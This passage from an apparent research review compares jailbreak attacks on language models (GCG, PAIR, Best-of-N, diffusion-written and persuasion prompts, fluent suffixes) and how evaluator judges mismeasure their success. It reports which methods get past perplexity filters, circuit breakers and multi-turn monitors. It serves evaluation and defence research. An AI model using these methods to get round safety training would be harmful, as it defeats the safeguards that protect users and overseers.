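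|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B, researchers' instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The benchmark uses the HarmBench classifier. The instructions matter a lot, as the two rows for Llama-3-70B show. The model missed 6% of the successes with one set of instructions and 42% with the other.

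If a judge made the same share of mistakes on every attack, it couldn't change their order. Let *f* be the share of failures it accepts and *m* the share of successes it misses. An attack with a true success rate *s* then has a measured rate of

$$\text{ASR} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f = f + s(1-m-f).$$

The measured difference in success rate between two attacks is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*, which is 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.55 for Llama-3-70B with the JailbreakBench instructions. A true gap of 50 points would appear as 39 points with the first and about 28 with the second, though the better attack would still rank first.

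A judge's error rate varies between attacks, though. On Vicuna-13B, the HarmBench classifier accepted 98% of the random-swap attack's answers, so at most 2% could be successes it missed. Its average miss rate is 18%, so it must have missed a larger share elsewhere. If many of those missed successes came from fluent attacks, the benchmark understates the strength of those attacks. Such errors couldn't plausibly close the gap between 82% and 19%, but they could change the order of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. False acceptances matter most when success rates are low. A judge that accepts 4% of failures could give an attack that never works a success rate of 4%, which is PAIR's rate on Llama-2-7B.

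Nguyen and colleagues also tested PAIR, and changing the judge again reversed the ranking. PAIR's prompts are readable, while GCG's are gibberish. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 34% under the keyword rule, but the rates were 8% for PAIR and 18% for GCG under the Qwen3 judge.

This is probably because PAIR rewrites the request, and the rewrite can become milder, so that the target answers it without giving the harmful information. GCG leaves the request as it is, so an answer is more likely to address the original request. PAIR also had up to nine responses per request, while GCG had only one, which would help PAIR most under the keyword rule.

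Later work supports the choice of the HarmBench classifier, with some reservations. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared it with three other judges and found that the classifier agreed best with human labels, both with and without defences. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, which included answers to GCG and PAIR prompts, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time. The best judge was JADES, at 92.3%, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each.

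People counted only 73 of the 330 answers in Mu's second set that were not refusals as real successes. None of the eight attacks that produced these answers relies on an optimised suffix. Over a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge accepted were failures. A fluent attack can therefore look much stronger than it is if it produces many answers that are not refusals but are useless.

### Newer benchmarks

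The benchmarks that followed in 2026 control for factors other than fluency. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 token searches on four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, and gave each search the same compute limit. They ranked the searches by how much each one lowered the attack loss. Two improved versions of GCG ranked highest, and the ranking agreed closely with one based on the harmfulness of the answers.

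BEAST and a related search that also builds its text from likely tokens ranked near the bottom. This partly replicates the N-gram benchmark's result on newer models, where BEAST also did poorly. But Ben-Tov and Sharif note that such searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the permitted computation. The test also did not reward fluency, so these searches had its disadvantages without any benefit.

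*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original settings instead of imposing a shared budget, which might force an attack to work in a way its inventors never intended. It reports the number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. PAIR was among the most successful attacks but also among those that used the most tokens, and others came close to its success rate with far fewer.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and found that their ranking depended on that number. With five calls to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's rewritten prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests. Best-of-N, which keeps sending randomly altered versions of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The ranking also depended on the target. At 100 calls, TAP did much better than Best-of-N on GPT-4o (85.0% against 54.5%)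 and much worse on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI (22.5% against 71.0%).

PAIR reached 79.5% on Llama-3.1-8B in this test, compared with 4% in the N-gram benchmark. The number of prompts can't explain much of that difference, since PAIR had up to 60 in one study and 100 in the other. The system prompt, PAIR's helper model and the scoring may each explain some of it. He et al. counted a request as a success if their judge, Llama Guard 4, accepted any of the answers. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, an attack that fails 100 independent times on every request would still be scored as succeeding on 63% of them.

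## Can natural wording make an attack stronger?

Under the shared filter, searches over tokens beat attacks designed to be fluent. But in other experiments since 2024, natural-sounding prompts succeeded as often as gibberish or more often. Most of these experiments compare different methods rather than the same method with and without fluency, so the wording is rarely the only difference.

### Two opposite findings in one experiment

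Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained a language model to steer harmless Reddit conversations towards unsafe text. The attacker model wrote a message, a target model continued from it, and the two alternated for three rounds. The targets were base models, which predict text but have had no refusal training. Llama Guard 3 estimated the probability *U* that a text was unsafe, and the attacker's reward was

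$$R = \alpha\,U(\text{reply}) + \zeta\,U(\text{message and reply}) - \gamma \log \text{PPL}(\text{message}).$$

Hardy and colleagues varied γ, the weight on fluency, from 0 to 1. Attackers with a low γ drew more unsafe replies but wrote messages with higher perplexity, the familiar trade-off. Among individual messages, however, those with low perplexity drew unsafe replies more often, both for the researchers' own attacker and for every method they compared it with.

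These are the results against Llama-3.1-8B, with the mean log perplexities converted to ordinary perplexities:

| Source of the messages | Perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, γ = 0.25 | 39 | 39.0% |
| Llama fine-tuned on toxicity-eliciting prompts | 34 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter | 83 | 5.7% |
| Provocations written by people | 72 | 3.0% |
| Untrained Llama | 21 | 2.6% |

The untrained model's messages were the most fluent but the least effective, because they weren't meant to provoke anything. Human-written messages had over three times their perplexity. The target model measured perplexity, so a low score means that the target might have written the message itself, which is not the same as the message sounding natural. The figures also come from a single training run.

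### How both findings can hold

The trade-off compares attackers with different goals, while the correlation compares messages from the same attacker. Suppose two attackers each write 100 prompts:

| Attacker | Fluent prompts that work | Other prompts that work | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for fluency | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 42% |
| Large reward for fluency | 27 of 90 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 28% |

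Both attackers succeed more often with their fluent prompts than with their other prompts. But the attacker that isn't rewarded for fluency produces fewer fluent prompts and succeeds more often overall. Choosing only the fluent prompts from a finished batch can therefore raise the success rate, even though rewarding fluency during training lowers it.

Low-perplexity prompts may succeed most because many high-perplexity prompts are failed attempts that only confuse the target. This is likelier than the reason Hardy and colleagues suggest, which is that the attacker is more likely to produce low-perplexity prompts. Their reason would explain why there are many such prompts, but not why a larger share of them work.

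Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, repeatedly trained an attacker model to prefer its own prompts that had drawn the most harmful replies, and measured the perplexity of both prompts and replies. Prompt perplexity predicted failure poorly except above about 100, and some prompts above that level still worked. Reply perplexity predicted failure much better. The judge almost never rated an incoherent reply harmful.

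The worst prompts in the first round were strings such as repeated line breaks. By the sixth round, incoherent replies had largely disappeared, although the reward did not include fluency. However, the training did penalise the attacker for moving far from its original language model, which favours ordinary text. Limbach and colleagues read these patterns from plots and do not report a correlation, so 100 is only a rough boundary.

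### Prompts written to fit an answer

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in anywhere in the text. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) fixed a harmful response and had a diffusion model write a prompt that might have come before it.

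This method needs no access to the target. It also needs no fluency penalty, because the model already generates text to which it assigns high probability. The prompts' perplexity, measured with the target models, was close to that of ordinary user prompts and plain harmful requests.

Lüdke and colleagues generated 2,000 diffusion prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any prompt worked. The prompts succeeded on every request with three ordinary open models, and on 88% to 100% with three versions of Llama-3-8B given extra training against attacks. GCG, which they optimised on each target, succeeded on 1% to 20% with those three versions. With 100 prompts per request, the diffusion prompts succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG suffixes made on Llama 3.

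The number of attempts strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. If one prompt in 200 works, 60 independent attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success, and 2,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one.

Limbach and colleagues ran a more even comparison on 60 requests. They judged 512 replies per request for each attack and required a harmfulness score above 0.8 out of 1, compared with the 0.5 that Lüdke and colleagues required. The last column shows results for the attacker that Limbach and colleagues trained, starting from a diffusion model of the same family.

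| Target model | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Trained diffusion attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 50% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 45% | 57% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% | 17% | 55% |

Circuit breakers interrupt a model's internal processing when it heads towards a harmful answer, and latent adversarial training makes a model resist disturbances to its internal activations. On the three ordinary models, the untrained diffusion prompts had no general advantage. GCG beat them on both Qwen models, and Best-of-N, which scrambles letters and capitalizes at random, beat them on Llama 3 with requests that were readable but not fluent. On the two hardened models, the diffusion prompts remained more effective than GCG or Best-of-N.

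The judge inflated these rates. One of the researchers checked replies that the judge had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence was involved. After this check, the success rate of the untrained diffusion prompts against the model with circuit breakers fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, which is still higher than GCG's 0%.

Some of the advantage may also come from changing the request. GCG and Best-of-N keep the original request, but a diffusion prompt doesn't have to contain it. When Lüdke and colleagues fixed the start of the prompt, success fell, in some cases because the model refused immediately. Limbach and colleagues also applied their training to PAIR's writer model, and its success against circuit breakers fell. They suspect that it had learned to ask milder questions, which drew slightly harmful answers more often but seriously harmful ones less often.

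### Persuasion

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* describes a simpler way to get natural prompts. An uncensored model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests seven times, each time using a different principle of persuasion, such as authority, scarcity or shared identity. The researchers compared these prompts with GCG, PAIR and an earlier persuasion attack based on logical appeals, and measured perplexity with GPT-2:

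| | Perplexity | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | not given | 19.4% | 1.5% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 21.4% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 15,896 | 46.0% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| PAIR | 45.10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 40.2% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| Logical appeal | 26.67 | 71.0% | 31.0% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 72.5% | 39.2% |
| Seven principles | 23.62 | 71.7% | 27.7% | 45.8% | 30.4% | 66.0% | 29.4% |

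All three readable attacks were more successful than GCG on every model. But among those three, lower perplexity did not lead to more success. PAIR had the highest perplexity and was the most successful on four of the six models, while the seven principles had the lowest perplexity and were the most successful only on Llama 3.

GCG reached only 4.4% on Llama 2 in this test, compared with the 56% Zou and colleagues had reached using a new suffix for each request, so the suffixes used here were probably not optimised for these targets.

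The persuasive prompts also had seven chances per request. If each rewrite had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 16.5% per rewrite would produce the 71.7% on Vicuna, and that is lower than the plain request's 19.4%. The true rate per rewrite is likely to be higher, because rewrites of one request probably tend to succeed or fail together, but the table isn't enough to establish that persuasion made a single attempt on Vicuna more likely to succeed. On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the same calculation gives about 5% per rewrite, well above the rates for plain requests.

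### Short, fluent suffixes

An attack can use natural wording without telling a long story. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a fixed, agreeable opening to the reply more likely. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead sample replies from the target model, pick the one that best combines harmfulness and relevance, and search for a suffix that makes such a reply more likely. They then repeat the process with new replies. The loss includes a fluency term, and the suffix grows only when the search stalls.

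On Llama-3-8B, the suffixes averaged 3.16 tokens, compared with a fixed 20 for the four rival attacks. Some were everyday three-word phrases. The average over 40 open models was 7.34 tokens, and on two of them it was over 20.

Xiu and colleagues then added a strict perplexity filter to Llama-3-8B, with windows of only three tokens. Their attack's success rate fell from 100% to 87%. COLD-Attack, which also rewards fluency, fell from 35% to 26%, and the other three attacks fell to zero. Xiu and colleagues ran their own search with the filter in place, so the fall to zero mostly repeats the known result that perplexity filters block gibberish prompts that weren't adapted to them.

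The 100% is doubtful because of how they define success. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 1 on harmfulness *H*, relevance *R*, usefulness *U*, non-refusal *A* and coherence *C*, and the reply counts as a success if

$$0.4H + 0.15(R + U + A + C) \ge 0.6.$$

A completely harmless reply with full marks on the other four ratings scores exactly 0.6 and passes. This matters for an attack that adds a short phrase to a request, since the phrase may lead the model to interpret the request in a harmless way. Xiu and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found the scores consistent with their own judgment. But their search also used the same five ratings to choose its targets, and the rival attacks did not use them.

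They don't report results for a version of the attack without the fluency term, so its lead could come entirely from its better objective. Mura and colleagues' LatentBreak, which replaces words with synonyms, shows that short natural prompts can keep most of their success under a strict filter.

### Fluent attacks that mostly failed

Natural wording can get a prompt past a filter, but the model may still refuse it. The audit in *Breaking the Assumptions* used fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. Its perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records. Those records come from 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be.

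Two models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, account for 315 of the 346 attacks that succeeded. Without any defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts. The audit included no gibberish attacks, so it can't show which kind of prompt is stronger.

Attack success rates can be unstable. Phi-4's rate was 24% without the filter and 11% with it, although the filter blocked nothing. The difference must come from variation in the model's answers or from the judge.

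Attackers can also use natural language in ways that have no obvious equivalent in gibberish, such as spreading a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. Four-turn attacks of this kind succeeded against all six models tested, even with a monitor on the conversation, at rates from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Natural prompts can change which model looks riskier

Wording can matter to evaluators even when it doesn't make attacks stronger. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated how likely a random prompt was to make a model produce at least 20,000 tokens. On most models, such prompts are too rare to measure by simple sampling. Their method tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest replies, generates new prompts from those, and repeats. Each selection multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 20% of prompts reach the limit after three selections, the estimated probability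 is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

The estimated risk depends on where the random prompts come from. With rare-script gibberish, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to have about one-fortieth the risk of GPT-5.4. With more natural prompts, written in rough English by a diffusion model, their estimated risks were within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

Prompts in rough English gave a higher estimate of risk than gibberish on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-20b, but a lower one on most of the ten models. Even the rough English was less predictable than real user prompts, so neither estimate directly measures the risk from ordinary users.

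### Why might natural wording help?

One explanation is that safety training covers gibberish better than ordinary phrasing. The results for Llama-3-8B fit this explanation. Circuit breakers cut GCG's success rate from 53% to zero, but they cut the diffusion prompts' rate only from 58% to 32%. Lüdke and colleagues also tested a version whose name suggests that it was trained on GCG attacks. Against that model, GCG succeeded on 1% of requests and diffusion prompts on 88%. They add that later researchers substantially reduced the diffusion attack's success by training a model on diffusion-written prompts, which suggests that the missing coverage was part of the problem.

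But this explanation can't account for Hardy and colleagues' results. Their targets had no refusal training, and low-perplexity prompts still worked more often.

Natural attacks may also work through their meaning, in which case they should survive rewording. When Xiu and colleagues had another model paraphrase every prompt before it reached Llama-3-8B, their attack still succeeded 98% of the time by their lenient criterion, while GCG's success rate fell from 42% to 12%. In the audit, average success was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% when a defence randomly changed characters and 16.0% when one reworded the prompts, so exact wording evidently mattered little to these attacks.

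An attack can survive paraphrasing and still be weak. For example, four models refused all 100 of the audit's prompts. Fluent text also doesn't always work through its meaning. Thompson and Sklar's universal prompt had fairly low perplexity but succeeded on only 3% of requests to a model it was not fitted to.

The third explanation is that better writer models have made fluent attacks easier to find. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models and found that success on the hardened targets rose with the size of the writer's training set. The largest set was about nine times the size of the second largest and 34 times the size of the smallest. Versions tuned to answer questions produced weak attacks, apparently because they had lost the ability to work backwards from an answer. They presumably still wrote good English, so the skill that mattered was finding a suitable prompt rather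 than writing fluently.

The gains from training the attacker also support this explanation. Against circuit breakers, the success rate was 62% for the trained attacker and 32% for the untrained diffusion prompts. The prompts also became more coherent during training, so better writing may have contributed.

Fluent attacks have probably caught up mainly because of better writers, and they probably do so much better on hardened models mainly because of gaps in safety training. To separate the effect of wording from that of meaning, researchers could rewrite successful natural prompts awkwardly, keeping the meaning but raising the perplexity. If the success rate stayed the same, the meaning would be responsible. If it fell only on models with safety training, that training would probably be covering odd wording better than natural wording.

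### Why did token searches win under the shared filter?

Some of the conflict between the N-gram benchmark and the newer results comes from the choice of target models. The benchmark tested standard open models, while natural prompts have shown their clearest advantage on models hardened against attacks. GCG also beat the untrained diffusion prompts on the standard Qwen models.

The number of prompts each method could try explains another part of the difference. PAIR could try at most 60 prompts per request in the benchmark, while Lüdke and colleagues tried 2,000. They claim that diffusion prompts take far less computation, but they don't count the computation needed to run the target model on all of those prompts. Comparing methods at equal numbers of replies isn't completely fair either, because GCG's search did much more work before Limbach and colleagues counted its 512 replies.

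The studies also tested different attacks. The benchmark's winning attack combined a token search with a long handwritten template, and the newer comparisons, which tested diffusion prompts, persuasion or short suffixes, did not include it. The benchmark did not test diffusion attacks, and its filter was lenient enough to let unreadable text through.

A fair comparison would run the template attack and a trained diffusion attacker under the same filter, with equal computation and the same number of calls to the target, on both standard models and models hardened against optimised attacks. The trained diffusion attacker matched or beat GCG on all five targets in the table above. The template attack is much stronger than GCG on standard models and might well keep its lead there, but it seems less likely to do so on hardened models.
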